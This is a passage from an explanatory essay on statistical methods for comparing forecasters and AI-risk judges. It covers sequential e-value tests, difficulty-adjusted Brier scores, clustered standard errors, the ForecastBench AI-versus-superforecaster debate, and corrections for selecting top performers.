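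A confidence sequence extends the idea from one hypothesis to every possible failure rate. The analyst imagines a separate bettor against each rate and rules out a rate once its bettor has reached $20. The rates that remain form a 95% confidence sequence. It has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size at once, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance.

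This protection makes the upper bound on the failure rate higher. After forty AI systems without a failure, the ordinary bound was 7.2%. With a confidence sequence whose bettors spread their money evenly over all possible failure rates, it is about 15%. Bettors who staked everything on there being no failures would bring the bound back to 7.2%, but they would lose all their money at the first failure.

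Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that e-values have less power than ordinary tests. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that this loss of power is often substantial when there is a fixed maximum number of cases. An analyst with a hundred forecasts that will all resolve on the same day has nothing to gain from stopping early and should probably use an ordinary test. E-values are more useful when results arrive over several years and somebody has to make decisions in the meantime.

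### Two good baseball forecasters

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, used these methods to compare forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight with forecasts from Las Vegas betting odds. Both predicted the winners of all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019.

The last seven games, the 2019 World Series between Washington and Houston, show how misleading a short record can be. Choe and Ramdas invented a Washington fan who gave the team a 60% to 80% chance of winning each game. Washington won four of the seven, and the fan's average Brier score was 0.274, better than the betting odds (0.295) and FiveThirtyEight (0.302). A constant forecast of 50% would have beaten all three with 0.250.

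Over the full ten years, the betting odds gave better forecasts than FiveThirtyEight. The final e-value was 2,979, which means that someone who started with $1 and bet against the claim that the odds were no better than FiveThirtyEight would have ended with $2,979. But the 95% confidence sequence for the difference between them did not consistently exclude zero until about game 10,000, after roughly four seasons.

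The comparison took so long because the gap was tiny, between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in average Brier score according to the final sequence. Always forecasting 50% scored only about 0.009 worse than the betting odds, so the two good forecasters had little room to differ. By the fixed-sample formula for even odds, detecting a gap of 0.0016 with 80% power would take roughly 3,900 games. Much of the difference between that and 10,000 probably comes from allowing a check after every game, though luck also affects when any single comparison becomes clear.

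If AI risk judges differed as little as these two forecasters, no realistic number of resolved cases would be enough to detect the difference. Most public disagreements about AI are much larger, so they should be easier to settle, at least when the questions resolve.

### Better on average, or only sometimes?

Choe and Ramdas tested whether one forecaster was better on average. Henzi and Ziegel's e-values test the stronger hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time. Rejecting that hypothesis proves less, because it shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point.

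In an example from Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster is slightly better than a second every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. With enough data, Henzi and Ziegel's test will correctly reject the claim that the second forecaster is always at least as good as the first. Someone who misread this as showing that the first forecaster is better overall would choose the worse one.

This happened with real forecasts of rain at Frankfurt airport. Both pairs of researchers compared the same two statistical methods for correcting the output of a weather model. Under the stronger hypothesis, the e-value was over 100 billion, which is overwhelming evidence that the first method was sometimes better. But Choe and Ramdas found too little evidence to conclude that it was better on average.

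Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test for comparing a new method with an established one, when the first question is whether the new one ever helps. For instance, the test could show that a new team of AI evaluators sometimes sees dangers that the existing team misses. But choosing one judge for every question requires knowing which is better on average.

Overlapping questions are another difficulty. Baseball results arrive before the next day's forecasts, but questions about AI can stay open for months while forecasters answer new ones. A bettor can't reinvest money that is still tied up in earlier bets. Henzi and Ziegel handle this by splitting the forecasts into separate series and averaging the results, which makes the test much less powerful. In a second comparison of rain forecasts for Frankfurt, the e-value was about 2,400 for forecasts one day ahead but only 3.2 for forecasts five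 days ahead. An ordinary test found strong evidence in both cases.

### How early could anyone have spotted the Bristol deaths?

A public inquiry investigated the Bristol Royal Infirmary after too many children died following heart surgery there. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, later applied Wald's test to the hospital's operations on babies under a year old between 1984 and 1995. With reasonable thresholds, the test could have raised an alarm once the national register of heart operations for 1991 came out, several years before the period ended.

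The two hypotheses in such a test are that patients die at the expected rate and that their odds of dying are, say, twice as high. Risk adjustment gives each patient a separate expected risk, so that a surgeon isn't punished for taking difficult cases. The formula appears in *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* For a patient with an expected risk of *p*, and a hypothesis that the odds of death are *R* times too high, the evidence is multiplied by

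- *R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*) if the patient dies
- 1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*) if the patient survives

With *R* = 2, a patient's death multiplies the odds of a problem by 1.82 if the patient had a 10% risk, but by only 1.33 if the patient had a 50% risk.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues also examined the records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering patients. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. It showed nothing unusual about a team of heart surgeons in London.

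The twelve-year range for Shipman shows how much depends on knowing the expected death rate. In Bristol, too, the alarm could not be raised until national figures were available. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998) also identifies the lack of a national standard as an obstacle to monitoring surgeons. People who monitor AI systems for serious incidents will probably have the same difficulty, because they rarely know how many incidents to expect from an acceptably safe system.

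These were also reconstructions by people who knew the outcome. A better check is to run the test on many hospitals and count its alarms. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* did this for 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007, looking for hospitals where the odds of death were at least twice those expected. In 83 yearly hospital records, the test raised six alarms and the state's public reports had identified five, so the test didn't produce many false alarms.

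When Wald's test is used as a permanent monitor, a long good record can hide a recent decline. A surgeon with strong evidence of safety from hundreds of operations could have many excess deaths before the total moved far in the other direction. Hospitals can avoid this with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up the logarithms of the same ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so good results can't accumulate and offset later bad ones. Someone monitoring a risk judge might want the same feature, because a judge who was good at assessing older AI models may be much worse at assessing new ones.

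### Sequential tests of AI systems

AI evaluators have reason to stop early, because each test can require money or an expert's time. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read financial charts, notes that evaluators routinely cut runs short because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing the model. It offers a betting-based test that remains valid when this happens. It also groups related questions before betting on them, so that they don't count as independent evidence.

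*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an update has made an AI agent worse. In its example, the agent used to pass 90% of trials and the developer wants to detect a fall to 80%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good update and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. A fixed test would need about 109 trials. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test would need about 54 trials on average, whether or not the agent has become worse, and 20 passes in a row would be enough to accept the update.

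Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built confidence sequences for a model's benchmark accuracy, so that an evaluator can stop once the estimate is precise enough. They also tried to use fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones based on earlier models' results, but were surprised to find that picking questions at random sometimes worked better. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) proposes e-values for ranking models.

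Of these, Zhou and colleagues' work on audits is the closest to risk judgement. Auditors of AI systems often examine only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one in light of the last, and stop when they feel they have seen enough. This violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. Zhou and colleagues instead treat the auditor as a bettor who wagers against whichever group of inputs the system seems to handle worst. If the system performs well enough on every sizeable group, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence that it falls short on at least one.

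In simulations where the auditor already knew where the weak spot was, 15 to 25 cases were often enough to prove it existed. Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

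Proving that a system has *passed* is much harder. The auditor has a fixed budget of cases in which to find a weak spot, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out. If a test wrongly passes a system at most 5% of the time, it can't correctly pass one more than 5% of the time before then. In the example with judges A and B, 36 quiet cases were enough to choose the lower risk because every case had the same chance of failure. But an auditor who learns from each attempt may be more likely to succeed on the next, so early failures to break the system are only weak evidence that later attempts will fail too.

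## How can results on different questions be added up?

Two risk judges rarely assess exactly the same cases. One red team may test chatbots while another tests coding agents, and forecasters usually answer whichever questions interest them. To compare their records, an analyst has to account for how difficult each question was. The analyst also has to account for how much the cases have in common, because forty results on related systems can provide as little information as eight independent ones.

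### Why easy questions flatter a judge

Suppose judge A always states the true probability and judge B is always off by ten percentage points. Each answers 100 questions. The event has a 10% chance of happening on the easy questions and a 50% chance on the hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Expected Brier score | Hard questions | Expected Brier score | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 | 0.09 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.218 |
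| Judge B | 80 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.132 |

A is better on both kinds of question, but B has a much better overall average because B answered mostly easy questions. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Raw averages also give forecasters a reason to skip uncertain questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question with a true probability between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecaster with an average of 0.09, for example, should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%.

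The safest remedy is to use only the questions that both judges answered. This requires no assumption about difficulty, though the shared questions must still resemble the ones the analyst cares about. But it discards every question that only one of them answered. If A and B share ten easy and ten hard questions, the expected gap is the correct 0.01, but its standard error is 0.018. If they share no questions, the method can't be used.

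### Scores relative to other forecasters

An analyst can keep more of the data by comparing each judge with everyone else who answered the same question:

relative score = judge's Brier score − average Brier score of the other forecasters on that question

A and B then don't need any questions in common, as long as other people answered both sets. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a version of this to compare AI systems. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead subtracts the score of the median forecast from the previous 11 people, which also helps adjust for late forecasters having seen more news. The peer score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is based on the log score.

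All of these assume the crowd is equally good on every question. Suppose the crowd is off by 20 points on A's questions and by 30 points on B's, perhaps because A works in a field that attracts experts. A's relative score will average 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 and B's will average 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so B looks better again.

Some researchers also divide by the spread of the scores on each question, so that the scores on every question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) did this to rank forecasters who had chosen their own questions, and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) did it to compare groups over 398 questions. Dividing by the spread can badly distort scores for rare events.

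Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and everyone's forecast is close to 5%. The Brier scores will be about 19 times as spread out if the event happens than if it doesn't, because a small change in the forecast changes (1 − *p*)² about 19 times as much as it changes *p*². Dividing by the spread therefore makes each event that happens count for far less than it should. A forecaster would get the best expected score by saying about 0.3% instead of 5%. For AI risks, subtracting the average without dividing by the spread is better.

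### Estimating how hard each question was

A fixed-effects model estimates the judges' skill and the questions' difficulty at the same time. It treats every score as a sum:

score of judge *i* on question *j* = α*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ* + noise

Here α*ᵢ* is the judge's typical error and γ*ⱼ* is the question's difficulty. The analyst chooses the values that fit all the scores best.

A third judge makes it possible to compare two who share no questions. Suppose A answers only the hard questions and scores 0.25, while B answers only the easy ones and scores 0.10. C answers both sets and scores 0.27 on the hard one and 0.11 on the easy one. A beats C by 0.02 and B beats C by 0.01, so the model puts A ahead of B by 0.01.

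That conclusion depends on C being equally skilled on both sets. If C is unusually bad at hard questions and scores 0.29 there, A will seem to lead B by 0.03. The estimate also contains the noise from both comparisons. If they are equally precise, its standard error is 1.4 times that of either one, and a chain of four such comparisons has twice the standard error of one. If no chain of comparisons links two judges, the model can't separate differences in their skill from differences in the difficulty of their questions.

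Item response models come from educational testing, where students often take different but overlapping sets of questions. In a common version, the chance that a student answers correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right if *a* is 1, and a 95% chance if *a* is 3. *An IRT forecasting model* adapts this approach to probabilities and links it to proper scoring rules.

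An item response model improves on fixed effects by allowing some questions to reveal more about skill than others. A question whose answer nobody could have foreseen should hardly affect the ranking. But estimating *a* takes a lot of data. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* retested forecasting questions after a month and found the question parameters reasonably stable, but it had to fix *a* at 1 because the sample was too small for a reliable estimate. With only a few judges per question, as is usual for AI risks, an item response model probably adds little.

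Hierarchical models assume that the judges' skills come from a common distribution, and pull uncertain estimates towards the average. If true skill has a standard deviation of τ and the noise per question is σ, a judge keeps this fraction of their apparent lead after *n* questions:

τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*)

With τ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the fraction is 50% after 25 questions and 80% after 100. A judge who scores 0.04 better than average over 25 questions therefore has an estimated lead of 0.02.

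Unlike fixed effects, a hierarchical model can rank judges even when they share no questions and no third judge connects them. Relying on that ranking is risky because, if the model assumes that all questions come from one pool of difficulty, it will treat B's easy questions as no easier than A's and rank B first, as the raw averages did.

### Splitting up a weighted score

Averaging daily scores can also give long-running questions too much weight. In a four-year tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, competitors updated their forecasts on hundreds of questions every day. A question open for 100 days produced twenty times as many daily scores as one open for five, so a plain average would mostly have measured performance on the long questions. The organisers instead averaged the daily scores within each question first, then averaged across questions. With *J* questions, this gives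 each daily forecast on a question open for *n*ⱼ days a weight of 1/(*J* × *n*ⱼ).

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, worked out how to split such a score into calibration and discrimination. For yes-or-no questions, with the one-sided Brier score from earlier, their result is

weighted Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²

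This is the earlier decomposition, except that each group's total weight, *w*ₖ, replaces its share of the cases, and *f*ₖ and *f* are now weighted shares of events.

Mixed topics are also difficult because the choice of which answer counts as the event is often arbitrary. "Will the treaty survive?" and "Will the treaty collapse?" are the same question, but if the treaty survives, the first wording raises the base rate and the second lowers it. Merkle and Hartman average the decomposition over the different ways of matching up the answers to deal with this.

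Merkle and Hartman's method shows why one judge beats another, but it doesn't correct for question difficulty. It requires every judge to answer the same questions at the same times. If some forecasts are missing, Merkle and Hartman suggest filling them in first or using a statistical model instead.

### What a pooled score can hide

Even a fair average can hide skill in one domain. Suppose two judges answer many questions that each have a 50% chance, and a tenth of them are about cyberattacks. On cyberattacks, A states the true probability and B is off by 20 points. On everything else, one says 40% and the other says 60%, so they are equally good. A's lead is 0.04 on cyberattacks but only 0.004 overall, while the noise per question is 0.2 in both cases. With the same test as before, detecting A's skill would take about 155 questions if all were about cyberattacks, but about 15,500 in a pooled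 comparison, including 1,550 about cyberattacks.

This affects real studies too. In *Hybrid Forecasting*, one group had a better average than another over all the questions but did badly on those that came with data charts. Difficult topics can also dominate an average. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on events in simulated worlds. Of its 300 numerical items, 82 accounted for 58% of the total error, and those 82 came from just three kinds of question. A ranking based on that total would mostly reflect skill at those three kinds.

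It therefore makes sense to report scores by domain as well as overall, as long as the analyst chooses the domains in advance.

### Forty cases that count as eight

Difficulty adjustment makes the average fairer, but it doesn't make related AI systems independent, or forecasting questions that a single news event settles.

Suppose *n* results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average has *n* terms for the individual results and *n*(*n* − 1) for the pairs:

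variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*² = (σ²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Independent results would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For forty cases with a correlation of 0.1, this is 40/4.9, or about eight.

| Correlation between cases | 40 cases count as | 400 cases count as | Most that any number can count as |
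|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.995 | 2 |

The last column is 1/ρ. If every pair of cases has a correlation of 0.1, even a million cases give no more information than ten independent ones. With an effective sample of eight cases at even odds, the paired test would have less than a 50% chance of detecting someone who said 100% every time.

Most of the correlation is usually within groups. If the groups are independent and each has *m* cases, then *n* cases count as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within each group. Forty systems in five families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each family, count as about nine. Raising that number above ten would require new families, however many systems were added to the existing five.

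In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the score *differences*, which depends on how the judges disagree. If one judge always gives higher risks than the other, a run of related failures helps that judge every time, and the differences are as correlated as the outcomes. Much of the correlation cancels out when the higher forecast comes sometimes from one judge and sometimes from the other. Public disagreements about AI risk are often between people who are consistently more worried and others who are consistently less so, so probably none of the correlation cancels out in these comparisons.

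An analyst also can't always measure ρ from the record. If one hidden factor affects all forty systems, it shifts the average, and nothing in the data distinguishes this from a real difference in skill. Someone has to use knowledge of the systems to argue that no such factor exists.

### Standard errors for related cases

When the groups are known, as when a reading test asks several questions about the same passage, an analyst can use clustered standard errors, which don't require a value for ρ. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced many AI evaluators to this method, which social scientists already used. Miller found that on popular AI tests, the clustered standard error can be more than three times the ordinary one.

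The method adds up the deviations inside each group before squaring them. If *D* is the score difference on a case and *D̄* is its average, then

(standard error)² = (1/*n*²) Σ over groups (Σ within the group (*D* − *D̄*))²

Deviations in the same direction build up inside a group, while unrelated ones tend to cancel.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of forty systems in five families, judge A beats judge B by 0.1 on every system in four families and loses by 0.1 on every system in the fifth. A's average lead is 0.06. The ordinary standard error is 0.013, which puts A an overwhelming 4.7 standard errors ahead, but the clustered standard error is 0.036, which puts A only 1.7 ahead.

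Even 1.7 overstates the evidence for A, because clustered standard errors can be much too small when there are only a few groups, though they work well with many. A value of 1.7 would just pass a one-sided 5% test. But A won four families out of five, and if the two judges were equally good, A would do at least that well 19% of the time.

Small samples cause trouble even when the cases are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, show that the usual error bars on small AI evaluations are often far too narrow. The CLT, or central limit theorem, says roughly that averages of many independent results follow a normal curve. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate relies on it:

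*p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed rate. After forty systems without a failure, *p̂* is zero and the interval has no width, as if the evaluator knew that failure was impossible. If the true rate is 2.5%, this happens 36% of the time, so the "95%" interval contains the truth only about 64% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist ones designed for small samples, such as the exact intervals that the seismologists used.

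### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench is the best-known attempt to rank forecasters who answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a computer generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of political violence. The rest are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two halves.

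The human side of the comparison is much smaller. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part once, in July 2024. By August 2026, their forecasts had produced 57 results on market questions and 521 on dataset questions (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). A dataset question can have up to eight forecasts for different dates, so the 521 results are not independent. If results on the same question had a correlation of 0.3 and came in groups of eight, the 521 would be equivalent to about 170 independent results.

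Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, state that the superforecasters and the latest AI models have no questions in common. The institute therefore adjusts the scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that the institute measures difficulty in two ways. For dataset questions, it uses a fixed-effects model. For market questions, it uses the Brier score of the market price, so the adjusted score shows how much better or worse than the market a forecaster did.

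The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench's market questions show why this adjustment is necessary. On the questions they answered, their raw Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. Those questions were harder than average, as market prices scored 0.077 over all of ForecastBench's market questions. Ranking by raw score would therefore put someone who matched the market price on every question above the superforecasters, whereas the adjustment puts the superforecasters ahead.

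In a simulation where the institute knew the true ranking, the adjusted scores had a 0.91 correlation with that ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment still isn't perfectly neutral. Dominus finds that the average forecaster does better against the market on questions where the market's forecast is uncertain, so forecasters gain an advantage from a set with many such questions. Correcting for this changes the superforecasters' lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

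The published number can also mislead because it can change when the forecasts haven't. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The average difficulty in the formula had risen as new questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

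The Forecasting Research Institute at first called the Brier Index strictly proper, but its staff corrected this after a reader's comment. On a single question, the index equals 100 minus the error in percentage points, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 0% or 100%. The rankings are unaffected because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

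### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of equal accuracy. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

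The true difference between Cassi and the superforecasters could still be large. By Dominus's figures, Cassi beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters'. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best AI models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the superforecasters could still be more than a year ahead on market questions, or the AI could already be well ahead of them.

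More AI forecasts won't narrow this interval much. Even if Cassi's skill were known exactly, the 57 human results would leave an uncertainty of about ±0.017. Halving that would take about 230 results from superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compares constantly improving AI systems with a single human effort from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while their usual method relies on discussion and revision. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that each question had about eight forecasters on average, while even its basic client jobs have 16 or more.

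This is a strong objection to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that AI has matched what those 39 people did in 2024. A frozen baseline can also put AI at a disadvantage. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, beating the market by 0.017 is harder today than it was for the superforecasters.

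Good Judgment also objects that the comparison is extrapolated from different questions. The institute agrees that this makes the ranking less certain, and says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The problem is probably worse for dataset questions, where the link between superforecasters and new models runs through a series of older models. An AI model's forecasts can get worse as its knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' analyses, cites a benchmark on which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. If an older model gets worse, the fixed-effects model may overestimate the difficulty of later questions, which would make newer models look better than they are. To limit this, the institute leaves out models more than a year past the end of their training data when it estimates difficulty.

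A third complaint is that the questions suit machines. Half the score comes from dataset questions, which reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. Good Judgment argues that some market questions are little different, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The institute accepts that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it considered Cassi's lead on market questions important. But neither half resembles a question about whether a new AI system is safe, which may have no data series or market, so parity on ForecastBench is weak evidence of who would judge such a question better.

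AI systems can also copy. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to them. Good Judgment criticised the institute for not discussing this in July. Copying can't fully explain the result, though. The superforecasters saw market prices too, and Dominus calculates that someone who simply submitted those prices would get a Brier Index of 70.9, against 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Most systems do worse than the copier. (Some of the leaders' margin may be luck, since ForecastBench has tested more than 500 forecasters.)

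Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, while Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. This is weak evidence. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled rate meetings a year, and the test began with the November 2024 meeting, so it can't have covered many more than a dozen decisions. They are also closely related, because one view about inflation can be right or wrong for several meetings in a row.

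Metaculus' contests are more informative because they involve no frozen baseline and no extrapolation. Humans led them "by a large margin", as Good Judgment said when citing them in July, but only up to 2025. Wilson reports much smaller gaps for 2026, which suggests that the best AI systems are now close to the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the new baseline, too, would start going out of date at once. A small panel of superforecasters who answered some of the questions in every round would keep the baseline current. After a year or two, it would also provide the couple of hundred human results that the comparison needs.

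## What changes when a judge was picked for a good record, or played for one?

Suppose a hundred judges with no skill each make forty yes-or-no calls about events that have a 50% chance of happening. On average they get 20 right, but the best of them should get about 28. A judge chosen beforehand has less than a 1% chance of doing that well, so people who hear only about the winner will probably be impressed. If all hundred then make another forty calls, the winner can expect to get about 20 right, like everyone else.

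Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean. Luck helps put a judge on top, but it doesn't carry over to new cases. Skilled judges regress too, though not all the way to the average.

### Allowing for the number of judges

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of judges. With a hundred judges, each must pass a test at 0.05% instead of 5%.

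| | One judge, named in advance | Any of a hundred judges |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls needed out of 40 | 26 | 31 |
| Chance of a false positive if nobody has skill | 4% | 3% |
| Chance of recognising a judge who is right 60% of the time | 32% | 1.6% |
| Chance of recognising a judge who is right 75% of the time | 95% | 44% |

Without the correction, about four of the hundred unskilled judges would pass the test, but with it, almost all judges who are only moderately good fail.

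The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and allows a few false positives, up to about 5% of all positives on average. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 5% × *k*/*m*. The largest p-value that falls below its limit passes, along with all the p-values before it.

Dominus applied this method to 527 ForecastBench entrants, testing each against market prices. After the correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. (The standard was a demanding one, because the test used prices ten days newer than those in the entrants' instructions.)

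Cassi's AI system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) both looked better than the market on an uncorrected test. The best of 527 entrants would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass a test corrected for the size of the field. Most of the field was clearly worse than the market, and Dominus counts only 90 entrants that might plausibly have equalled it, but even the best of 90 would need about 0.0006. If none of the 90 had any real advantage, about two of them would still look better than the market on an uncorrected test.

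Dominus still thinks it fair to read these two p-values without a correction, because other people had already named both entrants in July. That seems reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked so high on this leaderboard. The August test therefore reused many of the results that had drawn attention to Cassi. A cleaner test would use only questions that resolved after July.

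### How much of a lead to believe

A significance test gives a yes or a no, but someone choosing a judge usually wants to know how good the judge is likely to be in future. The shrinkage from hierarchical models gives an estimate. With its formula rearranged to show the ratio of noise to skill, a judge keeps this fraction of an apparent lead after *n* cases:

weight = *n*/(*n* + noise variance/skill variance)

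Suppose the hundred judges do differ a little, with true success rates that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise variance of a single 50-50 call is 0.25 and the skill variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, so the ratio is 100. After forty calls, the weight on a judge's own record is 40/(40 + 100), or 29%, and the rest goes on the group average. A judge who got 28 right is 20 points above average, and 29% of 20 is about 6. The best estimate of that judge's true success rate is therefore 56%, so we would expect about 22 right in the next forty.

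If the skill variance is right, this estimate needs no further correction for the judge having come first out of a hundred. If nobody has any skill, the skill variance is zero, and so is the weight. The estimate therefore depends on how much judges really differ, and measuring that takes data on many judges.

### Did the superforecasters stay good?

The best data come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project chose its superforecasters. More than 2,200 volunteers took part in the first year, when 85 questions closed. The project then put the top five from each of its twelve experimental groups, 60 people in all, into five elite teams.

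On 114 new questions in the second year, the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. Their Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.25, against 0.38 to 0.40 for ordinary teams (the worst possible score on the project's scale was 2). The researchers found no sign of regression to the mean. The project kept selecting the top 2% at the end of each year, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions.

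About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, citing Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next year's was 0.65.

This is strong evidence of skill, but the elite teams make it hard to say how much of the success came from picking the right people. Some of the first year's top scores must have been lucky, so we would expect some regression. There was none, which suggests that something else improved the superforecasters' results, and working with other superforecasters is the obvious candidate. The 70% figure also suggests an added benefit, because if scores followed a normal curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would still be in the top 2% a year later.

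Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, avoid this problem by leaving out the elite teams. They studied 743 forecasters who took part in both years and answered an average of 121 questions each. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people's scores agree across questions, was 0.88. If we use alpha as the weight in the shrinkage formula, 0.88 after 121 questions implies a noise-to-skill ratio of about 16.5. By that estimate, a forecaster keeps 48% of an apparent lead after 15 questions and 84% after 85.

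The same study contains a way to check this. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 on average. They then followed both groups over the remaining questions, for almost two years. The shrinkage formula predicts that the groups would stay about 0.53 standard deviations apart, and the actual gap was 0.54. (The calculation is rough, because people answered different numbers of questions.)

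Fifteen questions were enough to pick out a better group, but far too few to rank the people in it. Some of the lasting difference may also have come from training and ordinary teammates, which the project had assigned at random. The questions were about world politics and usually closed within a few months. A group of AI risk judges could differ less in skill, and rare events would add more noise.

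### Why the best forecaster may not win

Picking the top sixty contestants in a prediction tournament is safer than trusting the winner. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities were 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each. Each contestant had a typical error, and these errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant with an error of 10 points would state 40% or 60%, at random, when the true probability was 50%.

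In one-on-one comparisons, the perfect forecaster beat someone with a 10-point error 87% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won.

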